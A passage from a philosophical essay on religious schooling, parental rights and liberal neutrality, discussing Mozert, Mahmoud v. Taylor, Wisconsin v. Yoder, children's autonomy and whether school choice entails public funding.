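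Judge Boggs agreed that the county should win but thought his colleagues had misdescribed the complaint. The parents objected to the series as a whole, because they believed that it tended to denigrate or oppose their religion. He thought judges had to accept the parents' own account of what their faith forbade, and on that account the county was making them do something forbidden in return for a public education. He ruled against them only "reluctantly", because he could find nothing in the Constitution that stopped a majority from imposing its curriculum, provided it did not establish a religion. He warned that, under the court's decision, Jewish pupils could not claim that their school had burdened their religion even if their reading was overwhelmingly negative about Jews, provided the books asserted nothing as religious truth. Ebels-Duggan suspects that he would have sided with the parents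 if the question had been what justice requires.

### Exposure or lost neutrality?

Amy Gutmann thinks the parents objected to their children being exposed to other beliefs. She says they refused to distinguish teaching children about a belief from teaching them to hold it, so only a school that hid other views would have satisfied them. She argues that children who never learn that decent people disagree with their parents will struggle to respect those people as fellow citizens, and therefore that reasonable citizens would not make the parents' demand. Macedo likewise treats the case as a marginal group's request for an exception to a reasonable policy that the public has already settled on.

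Ebels-Duggan accepts Gutmann's argument against hiding other views, but she thinks the parents had a better complaint. They told the court they would accept lessons about other beliefs if teachers also said those beliefs were mistaken. She compares this to how schools teach about racism. They describe racist ideas and their history while making clear that the ideas are wrong, and nobody thinks this makes children racist or keeps them ignorant. The parents were asking for the second of her four models, and objecting that the county's supposedly neutral course taught their children a mistaken view of religion. If that is right, Macedo has assumed that the course was a reasonable policy, which is what the parents disputed.

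There is evidence for both readings. One parent testified that some ideas in the books were unacceptable even to read about, and Ebels-Duggan concedes that part of the parents' case was an attempt to insulate their children. Gutmann may therefore be right about some of the plaintiffs. But a political liberal has to answer the best objection a reasonable citizen could make, even if not every plaintiff made it. Ebels-Duggan also recognises that her comparison is limited, because schools do not try to encourage civic friendship with racists, whereas reasonable Christian parents must want their children to respect Muslims and unbelievers while thinking them mistaken.

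### Wolterstorff's dilemma

Nicholas Wolterstorff reaches a similar conclusion without any claim about what children infer. In a passage that Ebels-Duggan quotes, he observes that many Americans believe, as a matter of conscience, that their children's education should not be set in a religion or include religious practices. Many others believe, also as a matter of conscience, that it should be set in a specific religion and include its practices. A public school cannot satisfy both groups, so it "must discriminate, coercively" against one of them. Even a perfectly even-handed teacher could not solve this problem, because the second group wants an education set in one particular religion, which an even-handed teacher cannot give.

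Charles Glenn, a scholar of educational pluralism, denies that a secular institution is neutral simply because it leaves religion out. In *Educational freedom in the context of religion*, Glenn (2012) distinguishes secularity, a promise to be even-handed, from secularism, an ideology whose followers seek converts. He believes that some people who want religion kept out of everything the government is involved in are really secularists. He cites Paul Blanshard, a secular humanist who wrote with approval that keeping children in school until sixteen tends to eliminate "religious superstition". Blanshard's hopes are poor evidence of what schools do, though, and even Glenn finds it hard to imagine how a government could in practice avoid favouring religion, secular ideologies or a lack of all convictions.

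A defender of secular public schools could reply that the two groups do not lose equally. A Baptist child at a secular school misses something that his family and church can provide after hours, while a Muslim child at a Baptist school has to sit through prayers his parents reject. Galston's view that it is worse to make people affirm a belief than to forbid them a practice supports this reply. If a state could have only one kind of school, this would be a good reason to make it secular. But a state can have more than one kind, and Sunday school is not enough for parents who believe that all learning belongs within a religious life.

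### Replies on behalf of the common school

Schools can teach political respect without ranking ways of life. A teacher can explain that Muslims, Christians and atheists have the same rights to vote, speak and worship, and say nothing about which of them is right. Ebels-Duggan agrees that the state may promote tolerance and respect, and she thinks a teacher who openly holds one view can model them at least as well as one who professes neutrality. Separating political respect from judgments about how to live works for a lesson on the Bill of Rights, but less well for the stories and career advice that fill much of an elementary school's week, from which children learn what adults admire and what choices are open to them. To teach only political respect, a school board would need reading books that convey less about how to live than the ones Hawkins County chose.

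The argument from neutrality is also weaker for older students, as Ebels-Duggan acknowledges, because a sixteen-year-old can follow a debate without assuming that the teacher thinks both sides are equally right. The argument therefore gives a state more reason to offer a choice of primary schools than of secondary schools, and a country could consistently combine varied primary schools with a common high school. Wolterstorff's dilemma depends less on age, since parents who want a religious setting may want it until their children leave school.

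A third reply is that her test would condemn policies that almost everyone accepts. Pacifists pay taxes towards an army, though no argument for having one is compatible with pacifism. If the state may still keep an army, it seems that it may also keep a single kind of school. Ebels-Duggan answers that the state has no general obligation to justify its policies to every reasonable citizen, because sometimes no policy could meet that standard. Civic friendship is one important value among others, so the state should choose a policy that everyone can accept if there is one. A country cannot defend only those citizens who want to be defended, but it can let parents choose, within limits, the worldview in which their children are educated.

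This answer succeeds only if all reasonable citizens can accept parental choice, and Ebels-Duggan does not claim to have proved that they can. Some citizens believe that children of different faiths should grow up together, and they hold that belief as firmly as the Tennessee parents held theirs. Others will object on the children's behalf, and she concedes that there may be no education acceptable to everyone for a girl whose parents want her to see only a few careers as open to her. If parental choice also fails this test, the state has to weigh its drawbacks against those of common schools. Common schools could still be the better policy, but their defenders could no longer claim that common schools are neutral and that only the alternatives take sides.

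### The Maryland storybooks

Ebels-Duggan lists several possible policies without recommending a particular one. They include vouchers, charter schools with stated worldviews, regulated home schooling, and an arrangement like the one the *Mozert* parents wanted, in which children stay in the common school but miss the disputed lessons. In June 2025, the Supreme Court gave American parents a much stronger claim to this kind of exemption in *Mahmoud v. Taylor*.

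In the 2022–23 school year, Montgomery County, Maryland, which had about 160,000 pupils, added "LGBTQ+-inclusive" books to its reading lessons. The Supreme Court case concerned five storybooks for children aged roughly five to eleven. According to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Bolsters Religious Rights in LGBTQ Book Case* (2025), officials said they wanted the curriculum to reflect the diversity of their community, including its gay and transgender families. In one of the books, *Prince & Knight*, a prince's parents want him to find a bride, but he marries a knight and the whole kingdom celebrates.

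At first the schools told parents when teachers would use the books and excused children whose parents asked. In March 2023 the board ended both practices. An official said that schools could not handle the growing number of requests without disrupting lessons, and that other pupils might feel stigmatised when classmates left the room. More than a thousand parents signed a petition against the change. Muslim, Catholic and Ukrainian Orthodox parents sued, but two lower courts refused to order the schools to excuse their children while the case went on.

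The Supreme Court reversed those decisions by six votes to three. Justice Alito's majority opinion relied on *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, the 1972 case about Amish schooling. It held that the government burdens parents' religious exercise if it requires their children to attend lessons that pose "a very real threat of undermining" the beliefs they want to pass on. To justify such a burden, a state must show that its policy serves an interest of the highest order and restricts religion no more than necessary, which is close to the standard Galston set for restricting conscience. The Court concluded that the parents were likely to win on this basis. Until the lawsuit ended, the board had to tell them in advance when it would use the books and let their children miss those lessons.

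The county had argued that its lessons merely exposed pupils to ideas. Alito rejected "exposure" as the test and said courts should consider the children's age and whether the school presents the material neutrally or pressures pupils to conform. He noted that the county's guidance encouraged teachers to reply "That comment is hurtful" if a child said that a character born a girl could not be a boy. He thought that high school students might understand that a popular practice could still be wrong, but that very young children probably would not.

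Another part of that guidance illustrates Ebels-Duggan's argument. If parents asked whether the school was teaching children to reject the values of their home, teachers could say that the lessons only showed that "there is no one 'right' or 'normal' way to be". The board meant this to reassure parents, but a parent who believes there is a right way to be would hear a denial of her faith. The teachers' answer states substantive neutrality almost word for word, and the board treated it as a form of even-handedness.

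Unlike Ebels-Duggan, the Court still assumes that the third kind of school is possible. It objected to these lessons because the books were "unmistakably normative", and implied that a neutral presentation might be acceptable. Its ruling also concerns only religion. Quaker pacifists might be able to use it to avoid a lesson about military careers, but secular pacifists could not, though Galston would give both groups' convictions the same respect.

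Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, predicted "chaos for this Nation's public schools". Religion News Service quotes her warning that schools could not possibly give notice of every lesson or story that might conflict with some parent's religion. She did not think that exposure to contrary beliefs violates anyone's free exercise, and she pointed out that parents could still teach their religion at home and lobby the school board. According to The Dialog, she also wrote in favour of common schools because they give children of all faiths and backgrounds a chance to practise living together in a multicultural society.

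Alito replied that the county already excused pupils from its sex education unit, and that Pennsylvania, Minnesota and Arizona allow broad opt-outs without widespread consequences. He cited those states' laws but no study of how their schools had coped. He thought that if so many families opted out that a lesson became unworkable, the county was to blame for designing it that way. This does not fully answer Sotomayor, because excusing half a class from a story is harder than excusing three children, whoever is to blame. But the experience of those states makes chaos seem unlikely.

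### Are exemptions enough?

When parents object to a few separate lessons, an exemption is probably the best answer. The child misses a story that the rest of the class hears, and they all stay at the same school. Alito stressed that opting out gives parents no control over the curriculum. Uddin (2025), in *When inclusion becomes compulsion*, also denies that the ruling gave anyone a broad licence to erase gay and transgender people from public schools. But a district could drop the books to avoid the paperwork of exemptions, and the objecting parents would then in effect have decided what every child reads.

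Exemptions are less useful when parents object to a whole course or a whole school. The *Mozert* parents objected to a reading series that ran through eight grades, and a child who misses reading lessons needs someone else to teach him to read. The Amish parents in *Yoder* objected to high school itself and wanted their children to leave after the eighth grade. Pupils also absorb attitudes simply by taking part in a school, which the philosopher Eamonn Callan calls the "hidden curriculum," and a child can avoid these only by leaving.

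An exemption also removes a lesson without replacing it. One of the plaintiffs' sons sat outside the classroom while his class read *Prince & Knight*. This kept him from a lesson his Muslim parents rejected, but it taught him nothing about Islam. Excusing a child from some lessons does not make a secular school religious, so families who want a religious setting need a different school.

The Supreme Court recognised that many families cannot afford private school. Private elementary schools in Montgomery County often charge $10,000 a year or more, and one couple expected to spend at least $25,000 a year to replace what a public school had provided for their daughter, who has Down syndrome. The Court did not accept private schooling or home schooling as an adequate answer to the parents' complaint. Education Next's *Parents Win Key Supreme Court Test in Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025) suggested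 that the decision could strengthen the case for universal school choice, and the Court's remarks about cost give some support to that idea. But the parents won only advance notice and permission for their children to miss certain lessons. A district can grant both without paying for any other school, so parents who want public money for one need a further argument.

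## What do children's own interests require?

When parents object to a storybook or a reading course, they are arguing with the state about how their child should be brought up. The child is a separate person who may turn out quite unlike them, and a future citizen whose votes will affect people of every faith. The most serious objections to parental choice start from these two facts.

In *Moral Education in the Liberal State*, Ebels-Duggan agrees that a political liberal must justify school policy to children as well as to parents and other citizens. But it is hard to say what would count as justifying a policy to a young child, who, unlike an adult, has no settled worldview for the policy to respect or override. The state can look to the child's interests instead, and almost everyone agrees that these include food, safety and stable love. Beyond that, adults disagree about what is good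 for children much as they disagree about what is good for anyone.

### The Amish teenagers of Green County

The facts of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972) are a good test of these objections. Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were sixteen. Jonas Yoder, Wallace Miller and Adin Yutzy, who belonged to Amish churches in Green County, took their children Frieda Yoder, Barbara Miller and Vernon Yutzy out of school after the eighth grade, at fourteen or fifteen. Before the trial, their lawyer suggested an arrangement that Pennsylvania already used, in which Amish teenagers spent three hours a week in an Amish vocational school and the rest working at home and on the farm. Wisconsin's school superintendent refused because he did not think this was "substantially equivalent" to high school, and a county court fined each parent $5.

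The parents accepted basic schooling because their children needed to read the Bible and deal with outsiders. They objected to high school because it encouraged competition and worldly success and took children away in the years before adult baptism, when they were meant to learn Amish work and grow into the church. John Hostetler, an expert on Amish society, testified that compulsory high school could eventually destroy the Old Order Amish community in the United States.

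All seven justices who took part voted to clear Jonas Yoder. Chief Justice Burger, writing for six of them, accepted that schooling prepares citizens for politics and makes them self-reliant. But he thought one or two more years of school would add little for the Amish, who had supported themselves and obeyed the law in America for more than two centuries.

Wisconsin also argued that some of these children would leave the Amish and find themselves unprepared for life outside. Burger called this "highly speculative" and said the state had offered no specific evidence of people leaving, but his colleagues' opinions make that hard to accept. Justice White, who joined Burger's opinion, found evidence in the record that many children left when they came of age. Justice Douglas cited a rate of 30% in one Pennsylvania church and reports of up to 50% elsewhere. White thought some Amish children might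 want to be physicists or ballet dancers, and that the state had a legitimate interest in preparing them for lives they might later choose. He found the case close, but sided with the parents because the children had already had eight years of school and he could not say they would be unable to learn more later.

Burger's better answer to the complaint that Amish parents were closing off their children's choices was that it would apply equally to every church school below college level. He also argued that if the state could "save" a child from her parents by requiring two more years of school, it would go a long way towards deciding her religion.

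Douglas dissented in part. Buss explains in *What Does Frieda Yoder Believe?* that Douglas challenged the Court's focus on parents' rights. He thought that exempting the parents would impose their religious views on their children, so the courts should first ask any child old enough to have a view. Because Frieda Yoder had testified that her religion was her only reason for leaving school, Douglas voted to clear her father. He wanted new hearings for Barbara and Vernon, whom nobody had asked. Burger replied that the state had prosecuted the parents and had never claimed that they were keeping their children out of school against the children's wishes.

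Douglas was right that the children should have had a say, but asking them would not satisfy most of the philosophers who criticise parental control. A fourteen-year-old who has lived only among the Amish will probably want what her parents want, and these critics are concerned with whether her upbringing left her able to want anything else.

### A right to an open future

In a 1980 essay, the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children hold "in trust" some rights they cannot use until they are older, such as freedom of religion, and that other people can violate these rights in advance. For example, someone who cut off a two-month-old's legs would already have violated her future right to walk down the street, even though she cannot walk yet. Feinberg called these rights collectively the child's right to an open future. *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future*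 (Bandman, 2001) treats *Yoder* as the test case for this right.

Burger reasoned that an extra year or two of school might be necessary to prepare a child for modern life but not for life in a separate farming community. Feinberg thought that education should equip a child to choose whichever life suits her, without assuming which it will be, and send her into adulthood with "as many open opportunities as possible". This favours Wisconsin, since leaving school at fourteen makes it harder to become a physicist. But according to the Amish, high school closes an option too, because a teenager who spends those years there may never acquire the skills and attitudes that Amish life demands. We can't determine which loss is worse just by counting options.

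Millum argues in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future* that Feinberg never established the right. The example of the legs is misleading because cutting off a child's legs violates her bodily integrity now, whatever she might do later. It also destroys a capacity, whereas parents who choose a school usually remove only some opportunities to use one. A right to choose one's religion or career does not guarantee any particular range of choices, just as a person can have the right to own property without owning anything.

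Feinberg also suggested more directly that others may not make certain choices for a child now because they may not make them for her once she grows up. Millum replies that respecting people's autonomy means respecting what they decide at present. If Amitabh agrees today to lend his pen, it does not matter that he would refuse tomorrow. A small child has not yet made the choices in question, so on this view there is no decision of hers to respect.

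Taken literally, the right would also demand too much. Parents or the state would go bankrupt if they had to supply the means for everything an adult may legally do. Even a duty not to close options would be excessive. Millum imagines a father, Graeme, whose local church admits only people it baptised as infants. If Graeme turns down a free baptism for his baby, he closes that church to her for ever, but he surely does her no wrong. The same goes for a mother who takes a better job in a town where her son's new school has no music lessons.

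Most philosophers who invoke Feinberg's "right to an open future" mean something milder, that children should have a reasonable range of options. Millum finds this plausible but objects that Feinberg's argument does not establish which options belong in the range. Someone has to show why each option matters, and once they have, the right to an open future adds nothing. This criticism seems correct, but it leaves open whether children have a strong claim to some particular preparation for adult life.

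Galston (2012), in *Parents, Government, and Children*, also doubts that children have a right to an open future. He thinks the language of rights is too limited to describe what children can claim or what adults owe them, and that parents' convictions may properly shape a child's education within limits. Drawing on Mill, he would coordinate the child's interest in her own development, the state's interest in civil order and citizenship, and the parents' interest in living by their beliefs. He limits the parents' interest because each child has a separate existence, people differ, and a society needs civil order.

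### Schooling for autonomy

Eamonn Callan, Meira Levinson, Harry Brighouse and Rob Reich all think schools should prepare children to be autonomous, which Callan describes as being able and inclined to reason for oneself and to shape one's life accordingly. He insists that at some stage every child should engage, sympathetically and critically, with ways of life that conflict with her family's. She should consider them as ways she might live, not merely as facts about other people.

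Brighouse's reason is more practical. Children's temperaments vary, so some will be a bad fit for their parents' way of life and need to know about others. Green's doubts about how well parents understand their children support this argument, since they extend to straight parents with a gay child and hearing parents with a deaf one. Green also notes that the index of *Liberal Pluralism* lists parents' rights but not children's.

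Reich wants to protect children from what Callan calls ethical servility, in which a person's upbringing leaves her unable to question someone else's authority over how she lives. Levinson wants schools to be separate from the commitments of pupils' families, so that children have somewhere to try out other ideas.

This view supports Wisconsin in *Yoder*. Richard Arneson and Ian Shapiro criticized the decision at length on this basis, arguing that children have a claim to an education that enables them to examine their own values. But two more years at a rural high school, with its sports teams and competition for grades, might have taught Frieda Yoder very little about examining hers. Someone who cares about autonomy should care more about what a school teaches than about the age at which pupils leave.

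Ebels-Duggan thinks the objection from autonomy fails altogether. She defends schools that treat the parents' worldview as true while teaching pupils about others. For the objection to succeed, "autonomy" must mean something that children have an enforceable claim to and that such a school hinders. She argues, in what she admits is only a sketch, that no sense of the word meets both conditions.

Autonomy might mean thinking for oneself. On a strict reading, an autonomous person holds only values that reason alone can justify. Hardly any philosopher claims to be able to justify values this way, because it would mean refuting the moral sceptic on the sceptic's own terms, and writers such as Callan say they don't ask for this. On a looser reading, an autonomous person can ask whether her aims are worthwhile and give a thoughtful answer. Every school should teach this, but a Catholic or Muslim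 school can teach it too.

Critics may reply that autonomous people also need alternatives. Pupils at Ebels-Duggan's school learn that other worldviews exist and that the law will not punish them for adopting one. Callan wants these alternatives to be live options. If this means setting aside all one's values at once and choosing new ones, it is impossible, because nobody can choose without valuing something. Ian MacMullen, another philosopher who defends autonomy, suggests instead that a person should be able to question any one commitment while holding the others fixed.

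Ebels-Duggan thinks even this asks too much. In her view, schooling has served an adult well if it has left him unable to take seriously the idea of giving up his belief in racial equality. He can still ask what equality demands and why he believes in it. So it is not always good for people to regard their commitments as open to revision, and citizens disagree about which commitments they should regard that way. A state that wants children to treat religion as revisable and equality as settled may be right, but it has taken a side on a contested question about value.

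This is a powerful reply to anyone who values revisability for its own sake, but it is less effective against Brighouse, whose argument depends on children's well-being. A gay teenager's school might teach, kindly and sincerely, that any relationship he is likely to want would be sinful. He may know about other ways of life and be legally free to choose one, and still be miserable. Ebels-Duggan could answer that reasonable people also disagree about well-being. But she lists a child's sense of safety among the interests that the state may protect even against parents who object, and some of the harms Brighouse fears would be harms to that sense of safety. The state may then have good reason to restrict how a school treats such a pupil, though not necessarily to forbid the school to teach a religion as true.

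### Learning to respect other citizens

Amy Gutmann and Stephen Macedo are more concerned with the child as a future citizen. Gutmann thinks democratic politics requires mutual respect as well as tolerance. Macedo makes a similar case in *Diversity and Distrust*. According to Smith's summary in *Civics Lesson*, Macedo argues that Americans will have to make policy with people whose views are very different from their own. Schools should therefore mix children from different backgrounds, introduce them to a variety of perspectives, and teach them the values that a liberal democracy needs to flourish.

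On this view, Burger used the wrong measure of citizenship in *Yoder*. He relied on evidence that the Amish worked hard, obeyed the law and refused welfare, none of which shows that a person can deliberate with those who disagree. But the objection has less force against the Amish because Frieda, Barbara and Vernon had all finished eighth grade in public school, and their community kept largely to itself. Respect for other citizens matters most in people who help to govern them, so the case for two more years of mixed schooling would be stronger if the Amish sought public office.

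Smith sympathises with Macedo but doubts that he has shown public schools to be good at this task. For much of their history, these schools favoured Protestants, trained black and immigrant children for low-paid work, and prepared girls to be wives and mothers. Smith adds that nobody knows quite how to measure the civic qualities Macedo wants, so it is hard to compare public schools with Catholic ones. Macedo accepted that Catholic schools might do better on many civic aims and supported voucher experiments for poor children in failing city schools, but he resisted a general voucher system.

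The law professor Stephen Gilles, who reviewed the book alongside Smith, was less sympathetic. He claimed that a wealth of evidence shows that children from non-public schools are more tolerant and more engaged in civic life than public school children, though he cited none of it in the review. His main complaint was that Macedo had put contested ideals into civic education. Macedo wants pupils to consider whether religious demands conflict with equal freedom. Gilles thought this would lead teachers to tell Catholic children that their Church's positions on abortion and the male priesthood conflict with women's equality. A teacher could add that she was not denying any doctrine "as a religious matter", but Gilles doubted that this would do much to protect a child's faith.

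A school can teach children to respect Catholics, Jews and atheists without examining which religions treat women fairly. Macedo's case is strongest when he asks schools to teach this respect, which is quite close to what Ebels-Duggan wants. She accepts that schools which hide other ways of life are incompatible with civic friendship, but denies that a school must be neutral to teach respect.

Her argument is partly about consistency. Political liberals believe that citizens can respect one another while thinking others are wrong about God and the good life. If so, a teacher can say both that Islam is mistaken and that Muslims deserve equal respect. Anyone who thinks these messages conflict is rejecting political liberalism as well as religious schools.

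She also argues that a committed teacher has an advantage. Suppose a Lutheran teacher explains Buddhism as attractively as he can. His pupils know he rejects it, so they see how someone can be fair to a view he thinks is false. He can also tell them why a Lutheran should care about treating Buddhists as equals. A teacher who must appear neutral cannot set this example, because his pupils do not know which views he rejects. Some of them may conclude that respecting Buddhists means thinking Buddhism is as good as their own faith, and so decide against respecting them.

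This shows that a religious school can teach respect and that neutrality doesn't guarantee it. It doesn't show how many religious schools do so. Ebels-Duggan says that reasonable parents will pass on civic friendship because they value it, but this is true by definition, since she calls parents reasonable only if they value it. A government deciding whether to approve a school cannot tell which parents are reasonable in this sense, but it can look at what the school teaches about outsiders. This reply therefore gives the government grounds both to approve committed schools and to inspect them.

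### May parents raise a child in their own faith?

Feinberg expected parents to pass on their values, and Gutmann and Macedo assume they will. The political philosopher Matthew Clayton does not think parents are entitled to do so. In *Justice and Legitimacy in Upbringing* (2006), he holds parents to the principle that political liberals apply to the state.

Political liberals say that a government may not impose a contested religion or philosophy on its citizens, because its power is coercive, citizens do not choose to live under it, and it profoundly affects their lives. Clayton observes that parents' power over children has the same three features. He concludes that parents should use it only in ways that the child could later accept, whatever worldview she comes to hold. In his view, parents may teach her to be honest and just, and they may practise their own religion. But they may not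 try to enrol her in it, by baptising her or by sending her to a school that will make her a believer, and atheist parents likewise may not try to raise her as an atheist.

A strict defender of the open future would advise Graeme to have his baby baptised, because that keeps one more church available to her, while Clayton would advise against it, because baptism enrols her in a faith she has not chosen. Applied to *Yoder*, Clayton's principle goes well beyond what Wisconsin demanded, since it implies that the wrong began years before Frieda left school, when her parents set about making her Amish.

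Much depends on what should determine a person's values where reasoning cannot settle them. Clayton thinks her own desires and dispositions should. MacMullen also defends autonomy, but he thinks early attachments to parents and culture may play this role. His position is more convincing for small children, whose desires largely develop through those attachments. Families also differ from governments in practice, because a government can have no religion, while parents cannot bring up a child without showing her every day what they think is worth doing. Clayton allows for this by objecting only to what parents aim at. But a father who says grace at every meal and hopes that his daughter will join in cannot easily separate practising his faith from passing it on.

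Even so, Clayton's argument challenges people who think that the state must not choose a child's religion but that her parents obviously may. They need to explain why parental power is different. Galston's theory offers one explanation, which is that raising children is part of how parents live by their own convictions. But he agrees that the child's separate existence limits this liberty, so he has to say what protects her.

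### The right to leave

Galston's protection is exit. He lets groups run themselves by illiberal rules as long as their members can leave, and Green notes that he requires this right to be effective and not merely formal. In *Liberal Pluralism* he sets four conditions for it:

1. Knowledge: members are aware of alternatives to the life they lead.
2. Capacity: they can assess those alternatives if they come to want to.
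3. Psychological freedom: they have not undergone brainwashing or other non-physical forms of coercion.
4. Fitness: they could take part effectively in at least some other way of life.

Galston thinks the Court decided *Yoder* correctly, and the Amish meet these conditions fairly well. The three teenagers had spent years in public school, so they knew that other people lived differently. Burger thought employers would readily hire people with Amish skills and work habits. The fitness condition requires only that people be able to live some other kind of life, so it doesn't matter that Frieda could not have gone straight into physics. Psychological freedom is harder to judge. The law lets a young woman leave, but if everyone she loves is Amish and believes that leaving endangers her salvation, she may find it almost unthinkable to go.

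The conditions also require a good deal of education. A child cannot leave her family the way an adult can leave a church she dislikes, so anything that protects her ability to leave later has to happen while other people are still in charge of her. If her parents want a school that never mentions other ways of life, Galston must let the state refuse, however sincere they are. This looks like schooling for autonomy, since knowing the alternatives and being able to assess them is close to what Callan's looser definition of autonomy demands.

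Callan and Galston still differ in two ways. Callan wants people to be inclined to examine their lives, whereas Galston asks only that they be able to if they ever wish. Callan also wants pupils to consider other ways of life as possibilities for themselves, while Galston would be satisfied if they knew about them. *The Right to Reasonable Exit and a Religious Education for Moderate Autonomy* takes a position in between. It attributes much of the pessimism about this debate to the assumption that education for autonomy must turn pupils into rational choosers of their beliefs. It proposes the more modest goal of making sure that pupils are reasonably able to leave their communities if membership becomes too painful.

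That paper is right to call this a kind of autonomy. Galston can still deny that an unexamined life is a worse one, and he need not encourage anybody to leave. But he cannot claim that his state is indifferent to whether children learn to think about how they live. It has to insist that they develop some of the capacities that defenders of autonomy value, though for a different reason.

Relying on exit also leaves children unprotected until they are old enough to leave. In *Value Pluralism, Autonomy and Toleration*, Weinstock says that liberals who put toleration first tend to see no wrong for the state to correct, even when a way of life restricts its members' rights, as long as those members can leave. That view is more plausible for a woman of thirty than for a girl of ten, who may lose years of education before she can leave. Galston can answer this objection only by making the fitness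 condition demanding, but a more demanding condition weakens the Amish case.

### Schools that each side would refuse

Refusing a school can mean closing it or just declining to fund it. Macedo, for example, accepts that religious schools may operate but opposes general vouchers for them. The table shows what each position implies about the kind of education a state should accept, and leaves out funding.

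| Position | Would refuse | Could accept |
|---|---|---|
| Feinberg | A school that prepares pupils for only one way of life | A religious school that equips them for many |
| Callan | Separate religious schooling from start to finish | A religious school in the early years, with common education later |
| Levinson | A school built around the religion of its pupils' families | Schools that differ in teaching method or subject |
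| Gutmann and Macedo | A school that hides other views or teaches contempt for those who hold them | A religious school that teaches mutual respect, though they prefer mixed schools |
| Clayton | Any school that sets out to make pupils religious or atheist | A school that teaches justice and informs pupils about religions |
| Galston | A school that leaves pupils unable to leave their community | A strict religious school that meets his four conditions |
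| Ebels-Duggan | A school that suppresses knowledge of other worldviews | A school that teaches one worldview as true and presents others respectfully |

All of these theorists would reject a school that keeps its pupils ignorant of how other people live, even Galston and Ebels-Duggan, who defend parental choice. They disagree about a school that teaches one faith as true, describes the others fairly and prepares its pupils to earn a living anywhere. Only Levinson and Clayton must reject it for children of every age. Callan would want its older pupils to learn alongside children of other faiths. The other theorists would allow the school, though Gutmann and Macedo would prefer a mixed one.

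## Does a right to choose a school include a right to public money?

Most of the theorists who would allow a strict religious school leave open who should pay for it. Under Galston's rule of maximum feasible accommodation, the state must justify its restrictions on how people live. This rule seems to imply an answer about funding, and his critics pressed him to give one.

### Galston's reply on vouchers

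Macedo told the Pew Research Center audience at the 2002 Washington debate that anyone who took the rule seriously would have to accept a "very strong presumption in favor of funding religious schools as well as public schools". He argued that governments influence private groups through spending as well as prohibitions. If a state pays for public schools and gives religious schools nothing, religious parents could call that a burden, and he did not see why Galston would disagree. Macedo meant this as an objection, because he wanted legislatures to remain free to decide whether to fund religious schools.

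A fellow panellist asked Galston why the burden of proof should not fall on the people who want to keep the public school system. The panellist said that religious minorities complain that the way America funds its schools harms their communities, and that a regulated voucher system would probably keep civic order just as well. Galston replied that ending up with regulated vouchers was "not a reductio ad absurdum" in his judgment, though he did not claim that a state must adopt them. He added that many practical questions would remain after one had accepted the principle.

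His book is just as reserved. Macedo, who reviewed it for The American Prospect, observed that it takes no stand on voucher programs and defends only the right of parents to choose private schools at their own expense. Macedo was warning readers how far the principle would reach, so he had good reason to point out any demand for vouchers in the book.

Galston also accepts that the government could deny Bob Jones University a tax exemption. But the government had a public reason for taking away that university's exemption, and other colleges kept theirs. So we can't infer from this case whether a state may reserve a benefit for its own schools when it has no complaint against the others.

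Macedo supported voucher experiments in cities such as Cleveland and Milwaukee because he thought private schools might serve public purposes. A legislature that funds private schools for this reason can stop if the results are disappointing. A right to funding would be much stronger, since the state would owe families the money even if it would rather spend it on something else.

### The burden argument

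The usual argument for such a right has five premises:

1. The law obliges parents to have their children educated.
2. The state taxes everyone to pay for schools and spends the money on one kind of school.
3. Some parents believe they may not send their children to that kind.
4. These parents must either act against their convictions or pay for another school on top of their taxes.
5. A state should not put such a price on following one's convictions without a sufficient reason, and it has no such reason if other schools can meet the same standards.

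The conclusion is that the state should pay for the other schools as well.

Suppose every school spends $9,000 a year per child, and a couple with two children want a Muslim school whose fees cover only the costs the state doesn't. If the state allows the school but doesn't fund it, the couple pay $18,000 a year. If the state covers 60% of the cost, they pay $7,200, and if it covers everything, they pay nothing. Their taxes are the same in all three cases. The table adds two invented incomes.

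| What the state grants | State pays | Family pays | Share of a $60,000 income | Share of a $240,000 income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission only | $0 | $18,000 | 30% | 7.5% |
| 60% funding | $10,800 | $7,200 | 12% | 3% |
| Full funding | $18,000 | $0 | 0% | 0% |

If a family earns $60,000 a year and a different school would charge $18,000, the family will probably use the common school whatever its beliefs, so its legal right to choose does it little good.

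### Do dissenters really pay twice?

Supporters of vouchers often say that these parents pay twice, once in taxes and once in fees. Suppose the couple and their childless neighbour each pay $5,000 a year in school taxes. If it were unjust to make people pay for schools they don't use, the neighbour would have the same complaint.

The usual reason for taxing everyone to fund schools is that everyone benefits from living among educated people. Millat (2023), a lecturer at Harvard Law School, argues that the Supreme Court has abandoned this idea of education as an investment in the public good and now treats it as a consumer commodity that serves private preferences. Pluralists can use the same idea to argue that a Muslim school that teaches its pupils to read, calculate and vote supplies the educated population taxpayers are paying for. But Millat calls the investment "integrative", and on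 that view part of the benefit comes from educating children together, which a separate school cannot supply. People who agree that education is a public good can therefore disagree about funding separate schools, depending on whether they think children have to share a school to produce that good.

The couple's real complaint is that they can't accept the $18,000 of free schooling, not that they pay $5,000 in tax. The law requires them, unlike their childless neighbour, to have children educated, and the state offers to do it free on terms they can't accept, though most parents can.

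Critics reply that withholding a subsidy does not usually burden a right. Citizens have a right to publish newspapers, but the state need not buy them printing presses. A city that builds a swimming pool owes nothing to a resident whose religion forbids mixed bathing, even though his taxes help pay for it. Macedo adds, in The American Prospect, that general policies never affect every group equally, so some group can always claim to be burdened. If the state had to compensate every such group, legislatures could pass hardly any laws.

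The swimming pool differs from a school in that nobody has to swim. If the law made everyone swim once a week and only the mixed pool were free, the resident would have a much better case. John Coons, a law professor at Berkeley and longtime advocate of school choice, emphasizes this compulsion. In *Zelman was a step forward; now empower all parents to choose* (2012), he urges lawyers to ask whether a state that obliges parents to educate their children must, "as a right", give them the means to do it.

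Compulsory schooling does not by itself give every family a claim to public money. The law also obliges parents to feed and clothe their children, yet the state leaves most of them to pay and helps those who can't. By that standard, a family earning $60,000 may have a claim to help with school fees, but a family earning $240,000 does not. The richer family has to argue that the state already pays to educate the children of equally rich parents who like the common school, and should treat their children the same way. This is a good argument for equal treatment, but the state could also treat the two rich families equally by charging both.

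### Mill's scheme

John Stuart Mill (1859), in the "Applications" chapter of *On Liberty*, wanted the state to require a good education for every child but, for the most part, not to provide it. Parents would choose the school and pay the fees. The state would help poorer parents with the fees and pay the whole cost for children who had nobody else to pay for them.

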